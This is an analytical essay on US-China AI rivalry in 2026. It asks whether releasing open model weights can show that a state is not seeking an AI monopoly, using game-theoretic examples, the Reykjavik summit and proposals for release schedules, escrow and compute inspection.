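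The accusations of theft led to a formal warning in September. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes a non-binding advisory from the NSA and two other agencies about six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. That month Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

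On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule on access to chips, effective immediately. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, explains that overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users. The rule aims to stop Chinese developers from renting advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. It may make the next Kimi model harder to train, but it doesn't stop American companies from downloading the current one.

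Four days later, AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported a milder proposal for the models themselves. Three people told Reuters that the administration might require companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese AI. Officials hoped this would discourage its use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

The US government has reportedly held back from a general ban because of a fragile trade truce with China, fear of stifling innovation and demand from American companies, so the lack of a ban does not show that the releases had calmed Washington. When the chip rule came out, Trump was leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year.

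### The industry's defence of open weights

In a letter dated July 24, more than 200 companies and other organisations opposed premature restrictions on open models. Microsoft posted a version with the full list of signatories in August, titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The list includes Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and DoorDash but does not include Anthropic. OpenAI and Google also signed, though they keep their own best models closed.

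The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, let customers control their own data, and give defenders tools comparable to attackers'. They admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government for more compute for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and a clear distinction between ordinary distillation and theft.

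The letter's stated goal is American leadership. It does not mention China or argue that publishing weights would make governments trust one another. A Chinese official who read it would learn that many American companies see open models as a way to win.

The letter does express concern about concentrated power, but in the hands of a few AI companies. Some people close to the administration share the concern. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote in July that the leading closed laboratories were already a duopoly in revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Chan is inferring officials' motives, but if he is right, these officials think open weights help to prevent an American monopoly at home.

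### American models in Chinese hands

Chinese military researchers had adapted Meta's Llama by 2024, apparently in breach of its licence. They must have thought the model was useful, so its release may have narrowed a gap in capability. But their use of it isn't evidence either way about whether Chinese leaders saw Llama as a sign of American restraint, because an engineer who expects a war with the United States has as much reason to use a free American model as one who expects peace.

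Chinese military researchers have also used closed models. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that they used leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems, though neither company offers its models in China. These researchers seem to use whatever American technology they can reach, whether or not an American company meant to share it.

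Chinese government analysts knew by May 2025 that American export rules did not cover published weights, because a state think tank had translated the rules. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models that August. Yet a year later, according to two of Reuters' unnamed sources, Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos, which China could not download, against Chinese software. This is the most direct report available of one government fearing the other's AI. It suggests that publishing weaker models does little to ease fear of a stronger private one, though two anonymous sources are weak evidence.

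When Washington restricted Mythos and Fable in June, Chinese companies used the episode to advertise. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes a social media post by Zhipu, which had just released GLM-5.2. The company wrote that frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people" and should not be open to withdrawal at any moment. Its shares rose by more than 30 percent the following Monday. Anthropic did not serve China, so Zhipu's message made most sense for customers elsewhere who had just lost access or feared losing it.

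State media made a more political argument a month later. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), in the newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who said the talk of banning K3 showed American anxiety about losing a technological monopoly. They credited Chinese progress with weakening that monopoly and gave the United States no credit for sharing. A country with strong models of its own may well fear foreign domination less, but it need not trust its rival any more than before.

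### Countries that build neither

Governments without a frontier laboratory had a more practical reason to pay attention to the June order. Gordon reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually got access to Mythos through Anthropic's programme for defenders. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said the order was the first time a government had told a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to look at alternatives such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and capable Chinese open models.

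South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, and the founder of the Korean startup Upstage said the country should become as self-reliant as possible. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences, although Washington could presumably cut off that supplier too. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research thought the order would help Chinese open models spread, but that Middle Eastern countries would also try to build their own.

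Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments will build on open models and adapt them to their own languages and laws. It reports that China has overtaken the United States in monthly and total downloads on Hugging Face. On OpenRouter, the four most-used models in the week before the article was written came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi.

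These rankings show that Chinese models are popular, but not that people chose them as protection against being cut off. Downloads don't show how many products use a model. The OpenRouter ranking covers a week that was mostly over when Washington issued its order on Friday, June 12, so it cannot show much of a reaction. Price alone is also a powerful reason to choose Chinese models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and Fable 5 cost $50, about 14 times as much. Separating the two motives would require comparing use before and after the order, preferably among governments and banks that care more about a secure supply than about price.

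By October, some foreign users were worried about Beijing as well. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes anxiety among startups and research institutions that China's proposed export controls would cut them off from models they had come to depend on. The columnist, Catherine Thorbecke, thought Beijing was making clear that it could stop the flow of models, though it was not doing so. Beijing could only withhold future models, because weights already published cannot be recalled.

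Open models can also make a country less secure. In late September and early October, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees, citing public reports, say the attackers used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korean officials therefore have reason to want models that Washington can't switch off, but also to worry about who else is using them.

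### Signs of falling fear

None of the American or Chinese officials quoted here said that a rival's publication of model weights made them fear a foreign monopoly less. The congressional reports, the agencies' advisory and the think-tank assessment do not describe such a change either. The known American reactions to strong Chinese releases are mostly warnings. With the new chip rule, Washington also tightened at least one important restriction in the four months after K3.

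The lack of any public admission that a rival's open model was reassuring is only weak evidence that nobody felt reassured. An American official has little to gain by saying publicly that a Chinese company has made the country safer, and could expect an angry response from Congress. Agencies write threat assessments to describe threats, so reassurance is unlikely to appear in them. Governments also keep their frankest judgments secret, and the House committees' report has a classified annex.

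The lack of a public document saying that a government's fears have eased is only weak evidence that they haven't. As a rough calculation, suppose that a government whose fears had eased would say so in a public document one time in ten, and that one whose fears had not eased would never do so. Finding no such document would then multiply the odds that fears had eased by 0.9, so someone who began at even odds would still put the chance at about 47 percent.

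Even an accurate record of American officials' fears would be hard to interpret, because K3's release showed both that a Chinese company could build a model close to the American frontier, which was alarming, and that it would give the model away, which might have been reassuring. Officials could have become more fearful overall but still less fearful than if Moonshot had kept an equally good model private.

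An experiment like Quek's could separate the two. Researchers could tell every participant that a rival country had built a model of a certain strength, then tell one group that the developer had published the weights and another that it had kept them private. They could ask both groups how likely the rival was to seek dominance, and repeat the test with a model weaker than that of the participants' own country and one stronger. The participants would have to include officials for researchers to learn much about governments. Asking separately about economic dependence would also help, since American lawmakers seem to fear it more when a Chinese developer publishes its weights.

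## Whether a state seeking a monopoly would publish too

Neither American nor Chinese officials have said in public that a rival's open-weight models eased their fears. The models should not ease those fears if a state seeking a monopoly would have published the same weights, because rivals then cannot tell from the release whether the state is seeking one.

### Why an aggressive state would pay more to look harmless

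Patell and Guest study the hardest case for reassurance, in which one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage over its rival. In their game, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and State B cannot tell which. A can give something up to signal good intentions. After seeing whether A does so, B either starts a preventive conflict or waits. If B waits, A gains the advantage, which only an aggressive A wants to use.

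A hypothetical example shows why a sunk cost fails here. Suppose a preventive conflict would cost A 10 units, and dominating B would be worth 30 to an aggressive A. A restrained A would give up at most 10 units to prevent the conflict. An aggressive A would give up as many as 40, because it would avoid the conflict and then dominate B. If the signal requires giving up 8 units, both types send it and B learns nothing. If it requires 15, only the aggressive type sends it. The aggressive type would accept any sunk cost that the restrained type would, so no sunk cost can show B that A is restrained.

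Installment costs fail for the same reason, because A owes them whether or not it later turns against B. So the income a country's companies lose by giving away their weights is poor evidence of restraint, however large the loss.

Patell and Guest describe two further problems. The power-shift problem is that penalties that look severe today may not deter a state that has pulled far ahead, because it could be too rich to care about a fine and too strong for other states to punish. The type-shift problem is that a restrained state may not stay restrained. Elections and coups change leaders, and the same leaders may change their minds once domination is within reach.

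Even a small chance of such a change can ruin a signal. In the game, B should attack if the chance that A will turn aggressive is greater than the harm to B from a preventive conflict divided by the harm to B from being dominated. If domination would be 20 times as bad for B as the conflict, the threshold is 5 percent.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether A will get one. If B thinks there is a one in five chance that A will get one, it should wait as long as it thinks A is less than 25 percent likely to be aggressive. Real governments don't calculate this way, but the example shows why a signal that falls well short of proof could still prevent a war.

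### Giving away the advantage itself

A state that publishes a strong model gives up part of its lead, whereas the state in Patell and Guest's main example of a sunk cost spends something but keeps its lead. Patell and Guest set aside measures of the first kind, which preserve a balance of capability, though they admit that the line between balance and restraint depends partly on how one defines a decisive advantage.

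A release might therefore succeed where an ordinary sunk cost fails, since a hoarder values the lead and a restrained state does not. But a release can also succeed without revealing which kind of state A is. Suppose publishing would eliminate A's whole advantage, and either kind of state would lose another 8 units through lost sales and extra crime. An aggressive A that expected an attack otherwise would still publish, because losing 8 is better than losing 10. B would learn nothing about A's wishes, but it would have much less reason to worry about them because A's advantage would be gone.

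The release also reveals A's intentions only if an aggressive A would risk withholding the model. Suppose B would attack only half the time if A kept the model private. An aggressive A that kept it could then expect 10 units on average, halfway between its payoffs from dominating B and from being attacked. Suppose also that publishing would prevent the attack, but either kind of state would lose 3 units by publishing, and an aggressive A would lose another 20 from the value of its advantage. An aggressive A would then get only 7 units by publishing, so it would keep the model. A restrained A would lose 3 units by publishing and an average of 5 by withholding, so it would publish.

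A release is the weakest evidence of a state's intentions when the threat of attack is greatest, because even a state seeking a monopoly would publish to avoid being attacked. A release during a crisis might still help to keep the peace, but only if it closed the gap in AI capabilities between the state and its rivals.

### How much a release should change a rival's mind

How much a release should change a rival's opinion depends on how often a state seeking a monopoly would publish and how often a "sharer" would, meaning a state that is content for others to have the same capability. The figures that follow are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

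Suppose there are 100 states seeking a monopoly (hoarders) and 100 that are not (sharers), and a rival starts out thinking a given state is 50 percent likely to be a hoarder. If 90 sharers and 80 hoarders publish, 80 of the 170 publishers are hoarders, or 47 percent, so a release barely changes the rival's estimate. If 90 sharers but only 20 hoarders publish, hoarders make up 20 of the 110 publishers, and the estimate falls to 18 percent.

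| Share of sharers that publish | Share of hoarders that publish | Chance of a hoarder after a release | Chance of a hoarder if there is no release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 47% | 67% |
| 90% | 20% | 18% | 89% |

A rival that would attack at anything above 25 percent would hold back after a release in the second row but not in the first. The two releases could involve the same model, downloaded the same number of times, and differ only in whether a state seeking a monopoly would also have published it.

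In the first row, a missing release changes the rival's opinion far more than a published one does, because nearly everyone publishes. China may already be in this position. American officials would learn little new from another Kimi or DeepSeek model, but a sudden end to the releases would alarm them, even if the companies had stopped for commercial reasons.

Weak evidence can add up if each piece is independent, but releases usually aren't. Ten independent releases like the one in the first row would lower the chance that a state is a hoarder from 50 to 24 percent. But a hoarder that published one model because it trailed the best foreign ones would publish the next nine for the same reason, so a rival that counted all ten separately would become much too confident that the state was not hoarding.

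### When only a sharer would publish

The share of hoarders that would publish depends on what they would lose by doing so. Suppose, again for illustration, that publishing brings either kind of state a benefit of 10 in customers, influence and goodwill. Both kinds also lose *p* from proliferation, since criminals get the model too. A hoarder additionally loses *a*, the advantage it had before its rivals caught up. Both losses grow as the published model gets closer to the best one in existence.

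| Lag behind the best model | *p* | *a* | Sharer's net gain | Hoarder's net gain | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | Both |
| Shorter | 6 | 20 | 4 | −16 | Only the sharer |
| None | 15 | 20 or more | −5 | −25 or worse | Neither |

With a long lag, the model is so weak by the time of release that a hoarder loses little by sharing it, so it publishes and gets the 10. With a shorter lag, publishing still benefits the sharer but not the hoarder, so a rival that sees the weights can conclude that the state is not a hoarder. With no lag, even the sharer keeps the model private because of the harm that criminals could do with it. A rival that treated the missing release as proof of hoarding would then mistake the sharer for a hoarder.

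The most informative releases therefore tend to be among the most dangerous. The abilities that would make a hoarder reluctant to release a model, such as finding unpatched software flaws, are often the ones a criminal would most want. A rival learns something from a release only if *p* is below 10 and *p* + *a* is above 10. The range of *p* that meets both conditions is wide for a model that would greatly help armies but hardly help criminals, and narrow for one that would mostly help people write ransomware.

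A model so large that it needs a data centre to run is more useful to a government than to a lone criminal, so *a* is large compared with *p*. Its size offers limited protection, though, because anyone with a credit card can rent the model once a hosting company offers it.

A state might also publish because it cares little about the harm. Commey allows for a laboratory that counts only a share of the damage it causes. A sharer that counted only a third of the harm from proliferation would treat the 15 in the last row as 5, and would publish its best model. Its rival could reasonably conclude that it was not hoarding, but also that it cared little about harm to others.

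The weakest assumption in the example is that both kinds of state gain the same 10. On Patell and Guest's argument, a hoarder gains more from being trusted, because trust gives it time to dominate. If the hoarder's benefit in the middle row were 30 instead of 10, it would gain 4 by publishing, as much as the sharer, and observers could not tell from the release which kind of state had published. Publishing would still be rational for a hoarder that expected to regain its lead with a later model.

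Yoder discusses a partial remedy, in which a government facing a rising power can contain it to a limited degree however the rising power behaves. Friendly gestures then benefit the rising power less, so a hostile one has less reason to fake them. Suppose the United States kept some controls on advanced chips however many models China published, and this cut the benefit of publishing from 10 to 7. In the long-lag row, the sharer would still gain 4 by publishing, but the hoarder would lose 1. Because only the sharer would gain, the United States could use a release to tell the two apart, which it couldn't do before.

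This only works if the benefit comes from American goodwill. Chinese companies publish mostly to win customers, and chip controls do not take those customers away. Controls might even give a company short of chips more reason to let others run its models. If the United States reduced the benefit below 3, neither kind of state would publish.

### Leading and trailing publishers

A state that trails its rival loses little by publishing, because the rival already has something better. In the table's terms, *a* is close to zero between the two. If China were some months behind the United States, it would have almost the same reasons to publish whether it wanted to dominate the world or only to keep up.

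Companies' behavior fits this pattern. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared major language models with the best open model available when each came out. A model that scored 10 points higher than that open model, on a 100-point scale, was about 10 or 11 percentage points less likely to be open. For-profit developers were less likely to publish than others, although big technology companies published more than other for-profit developers.

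Habibi explains this as a choice between speed and income. A company that publishes its model gets outside help improving it and can use the improvements in its other products, but it gives up the income it could earn immediately by keeping the model closed. That income is higher when the model is far ahead of the open alternatives. Habibi also predicts that companies with a moderate share of the products that could use the model will publish most, because companies with a small share need the income and a company that owned nearly all the products would gain little from outsiders' work.

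The study measures companies' leads over open models, not countries' leads over each other, and it dates from January 2025, before most of the Chinese releases that matter here. But it suggests that developers tend to publish less as they pull ahead, whatever their governments want. If leading US companies usually withhold their models for ordinary commercial reasons, then their failure to publish is also only weak evidence that the United States is hoarding AI.

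Suppose the best model is published in 10 percent of leading states that are sharers and 5 percent of those that are hoarders. A rival that started at even odds and saw no release would raise its estimate that the leader is a hoarder only from 50 to 51 percent. If it saw a release, it would lower that estimate to 33 percent. Chinese officials should therefore infer little from OpenAI and Anthropic keeping their best weights private, but they would have good reason to pay attention if either company released them.

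Different countries can also draw different conclusions from the same release. China trails the United States in AI but is well ahead of Indonesia, so when Moonshot publishes a model, China gives up some possible leverage over Indonesia but none over the United States. An Indonesian official can therefore reasonably draw a stronger conclusion from the release than an American official can, although American alternatives already limited China's leverage over Indonesia.

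Yoder argues that a state's conduct is most revealing at the height of its power, when other countries can do least to restrain it. If China took a clear lead in AI and kept publishing its models, it would be giving away something the United States lacked. It would also be harder to argue that China was a rising power biding its time, because it would no longer have a reason to wait. Until China takes that lead, American officials are mostly observing how it behaves while it trails.

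### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

In October 1986, US President Ronald Reagan offered to share technology with the Soviet Union from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme he had started to develop defences against nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had suggested that the United States might strike first and then use such defences to stop the Soviet Union from retaliating. In today's terms, he feared that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

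The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the afternoon of October 11, when the two leaders met at Reykjavik, records Reagan's answer. He said the United States had no such aim and would agree "now" to a treaty committing it to share the benefits of strategic defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He said he wanted everyone to have the system and was not building it for superiority.

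Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously because the Americans would not give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. Sharing their most advanced technology would take "a second American Revolution", he said, and he did not expect one. Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not benefit from it. Gorbachev answered that he did not think the president knew what the project contained.

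Reagan tried again the next morning. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session, he said the United States would share its research out of self-interest, because a technology that everyone had would threaten no one. Gorbachev still insisted that both countries commit for ten years to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and that SDI research stay in the laboratory. He wanted to limit what the Americans could do, and Reagan was offering a promise to share the technology afterwards.

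Reagan may have been sincere, but he was promising to share something that did not yet exist. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit quotes American talking points from two days later, which describe SDI as a programme to demonstrate by the early 1990s that effective defences were feasible. The United States could have shared a working shield only after building one. By then it would have had the most to gain by refusing, and quite possibly a different president. Patell and Guest's power-shift and type-shift problems therefore both apply.

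An open-weight release avoids this difficulty for the model released. American engineers who have downloaded Kimi K3 do not have to rely on what Xi Jinping says about sharing it. Similarly, if Reagan had been able to hand Gorbachev a complete, working defence system at Reykjavik, Gorbachev could not have objected that the United States would not even share milk factories.

But a completed transfer helps a recipient only if it can use what it receives. Gorbachev told Reagan that the Soviet Union would not build its own strategic defence and would respond differently, noting that the Americans had money and could do things the Soviets could not. Even complete blueprints might not have restored the balance. A country that downloads a very large model but has few chips is in a similar position.

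Gorbachev's remark about milk factories also illustrates how much past behavior can show. If a country refuses to sell its rival ordinary machinery, the rival has good reason to doubt that it would share its most powerful weapon. A willingness to sell the machinery is much weaker evidence that it would share the weapon, because a country could sell milk factories and still keep the weapon to itself. Similarly, China's record of publishing models that trail the best American ones removes one reason to expect hoarding, but it does not show what China would do with a decisive model.

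Reagan also offered a better kind of evidence. He reminded Gorbachev that after the Second World War only the United States had nuclear weapons, and that it had offered to put them under international control. According to the record, he said, "We could have dictated to the whole world, but we didn't", and Gorbachev said he would like to turn to his next question. Reagan's claim was about how his country behaved while it was far ahead, which is what a fearful rival most needs to know.

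### A release schedule fixed in advance

A government could make its releases stronger evidence that it isn't seeking a monopoly by committing to them before it knew how valuable the models would be. For example, it might require its developers to publish the weights of every frontier model six months after training ended, regardless of the model's capabilities. A state seeking a monopoly would find this harder to accept than a single release, since it might have to publish the model that would give it a decisive advantage.

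The deadline for publishing a model would have to run from the end of training, not from the date the model went on sale. Otherwise a state could keep its best model to itself forever and still comply, by never selling it. Rivals would therefore need some way to learn when a training run had finished, which they can't determine from any published file.

A longer delay gives defenders more time to repair software, which lowers *p*, but it also lowers *a*, because the publisher keeps its lead for longer. If the delay is long enough, a hoarder would be happy to make every release on the schedule. The delay also has to be shorter than the time in which a lead could become decisive. If AI began to speed up its own development, six months might be far too long.

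Defenders could use part of the delay as a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory, a defender and an attacker, with the laboratory choosing when each of the others gets its AI model. If both get it at the same time, the attacker benefits more, because a defender has to build and test a repair while an attacker only has to exploit the flaw. Giving the defender the AI model first was the laboratory's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of runs of the paper's model. The inputs were estimates elicited with language models, so the percentages are no more reliable than those estimates.

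A head start could make the most informative releases worthwhile for a sharer. If it cut *p* from 15 to 8 for a model with no lag, a sharer would gain 2 by publishing, and a hoarder would still lose a great deal. But the rival would have to be confident that the general release would follow. Commey assumes that a laboratory can commit to the timing it announces. Without that assumption, a private early release to a state's own companies and agencies looks much like hoarding.

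A schedule is a promise, so Gorbachev's objection applies to it. Patell and Guest would answer the objection by attaching a penalty for breaking the promise. In their game, even an aggressive state behaves if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. Aggressive and non-aggressive states then both make the promise and keep it, so the rival can't tell them apart but doesn't need to.

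Public embarrassment is unlikely to be a large enough penalty. Yoder notes that voters tend to punish leaders for looking weak, and cites experiments in which breaking an assurance hurt leaders less than backing down from a threat, or not at all. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment with a more encouraging result, but they too doubt that reputation alone could restrain a state on the verge of dominating everyone else.

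They suggest that the state put something valuable in escrow with a third party, which could destroy or keep it if the state broke its word. Their most practical example is chips. The United States could place a large number of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so it could leave them there indefinitely. If it missed a scheduled release, it would lose them. It is hard to decide how many chips would be enough, because a state that expected to dominate the world might accept losing almost any number. It might also be strong enough to take them back by force.

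The third party could instead hold the weights and publish them on the agreed day. The developer could not then back out of publishing a model it had already deposited. But the stored weights would be a very attractive target for thieves, and the arrangement would not cover models that a state never deposited.

### Matched releases

Two rivals could also publish in rounds, each releasing a model of roughly the same strength at the same time. Neither would have to go first and hope the other followed. If one side stopped, the other would see it at once and could stop too, having released at most one model without getting one in return.

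When two states match each other's releases, publishing is safer for each but reveals less about its intentions. Yoder argues that an arms-control agreement shows good intentions only if it favors the other side, since a hostile state would also sign one that left it no worse off. Similarly, if the United States and China each gave up the same amount, a state seeking a monopoly might take part to slow its rival down. Matched releases are therefore better suited to keeping the two countries level than to showing either one the other's intentions.

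Keeping level would be difficult while one country led. If the United States published its best model and China published a weaker one, only the United States would give up a lead. The two could instead agree to publish models no more than, say, three months behind their own best. The leader would then give away more, and each side would need to know what the other's best model was.

Public releases also give everyone else the model's capabilities. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way for states to share leading models only with each other. It relies on proposed chips that could let outsiders verify how their owners were using them and block uses that broke agreed rules. A developer could load a model onto a rival's chips if they were of this type. The rival could then use the model privately, and the developer could never withdraw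 it. A companion report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), adds that the rival could not modify the model, pass it on or remove its safeguards.

Private sharing would let a state send an informative signal without a dangerous release. Suppose that it reduced *p* to 1 and left *a* at 20. Suppose also that the benefit fell from 10 to 5, because private sharing would bring in fewer customers than a public release. A sharer would gain 4 and a hoarder would lose 16. The rival would get as clear a signal as in the middle row of the table, and criminals would get almost nothing.

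The chips do not exist yet, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that developing them could take several years. A government would also have to trust that the hardware contained no hidden kill switch or means of spying on it. Because the model would be sealed, the rival's scientists could not examine or retrain it as they can with published weights. Countries such as Brazil and Indonesia would benefit only if the two powers chose to include them.

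Sharing models would not equalise power by itself, because the country with more compute could run more copies. The report on international security therefore lists sharing alongside limits on the total compute in data centres, which governments could monitor by tracking the supply of chips. Another of its options would let each group of states disable much of the others' AI compute. According to the report, states probably would not use this veto regularly, but a country that was falling behind could threaten to use it to bargain for a slower pace or for access to the leader's models.

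### Adding inspection or compute disclosure

A release reveals little about what else a state has, so the obvious complement is a check for hidden models. CSET counts checks on chip use among its installment costs, so on Patell and Guest's argument their cost alone would prove nothing. The checks are useful because they might catch a state that is hoarding models.

In the earlier example, a rival who saw the release thought there was a 47 percent chance that the state was a hoarder. If inspectors then look for secret models and find nothing, that chance falls to 21 percent, assuming they would find a hoarder's secret model 70 percent of the time and would never accuse a sharer by mistake. That is nearly as low as the 18 percent in the example where hoarders rarely published, but the state doesn't have to give criminals a more dangerous model.

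Releases could help inspectors. If a country declared its large training runs, inspectors could try to match each one with a publicly available model. They would need an explanation for any run without a match, such as a failed experiment or a model still in testing. A published model that matched no declared run would be more serious, since it would show that someone had trained it outside the declared sites. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes this last point, and suggests that a company would hesitate to spend heavily on a secret model that it could never sell without exposing the run.

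But an army has nothing to sell. The same report also acknowledges that checks at selected data centres don't show what happens at others. A state could also let some of its chips "go missing" and use them in secret.

A country could start by disclosing how many advanced chips it has, where they are, and which large training runs it has finished. This requires no new hardware, but rivals would have to check the figures against what they know from chip sales, electricity use and satellite images. Lying would be risky for a state seeking a monopoly, because rivals might discover the lie while they could still respond, but an accurate declaration would show them which sites and training runs to investigate.
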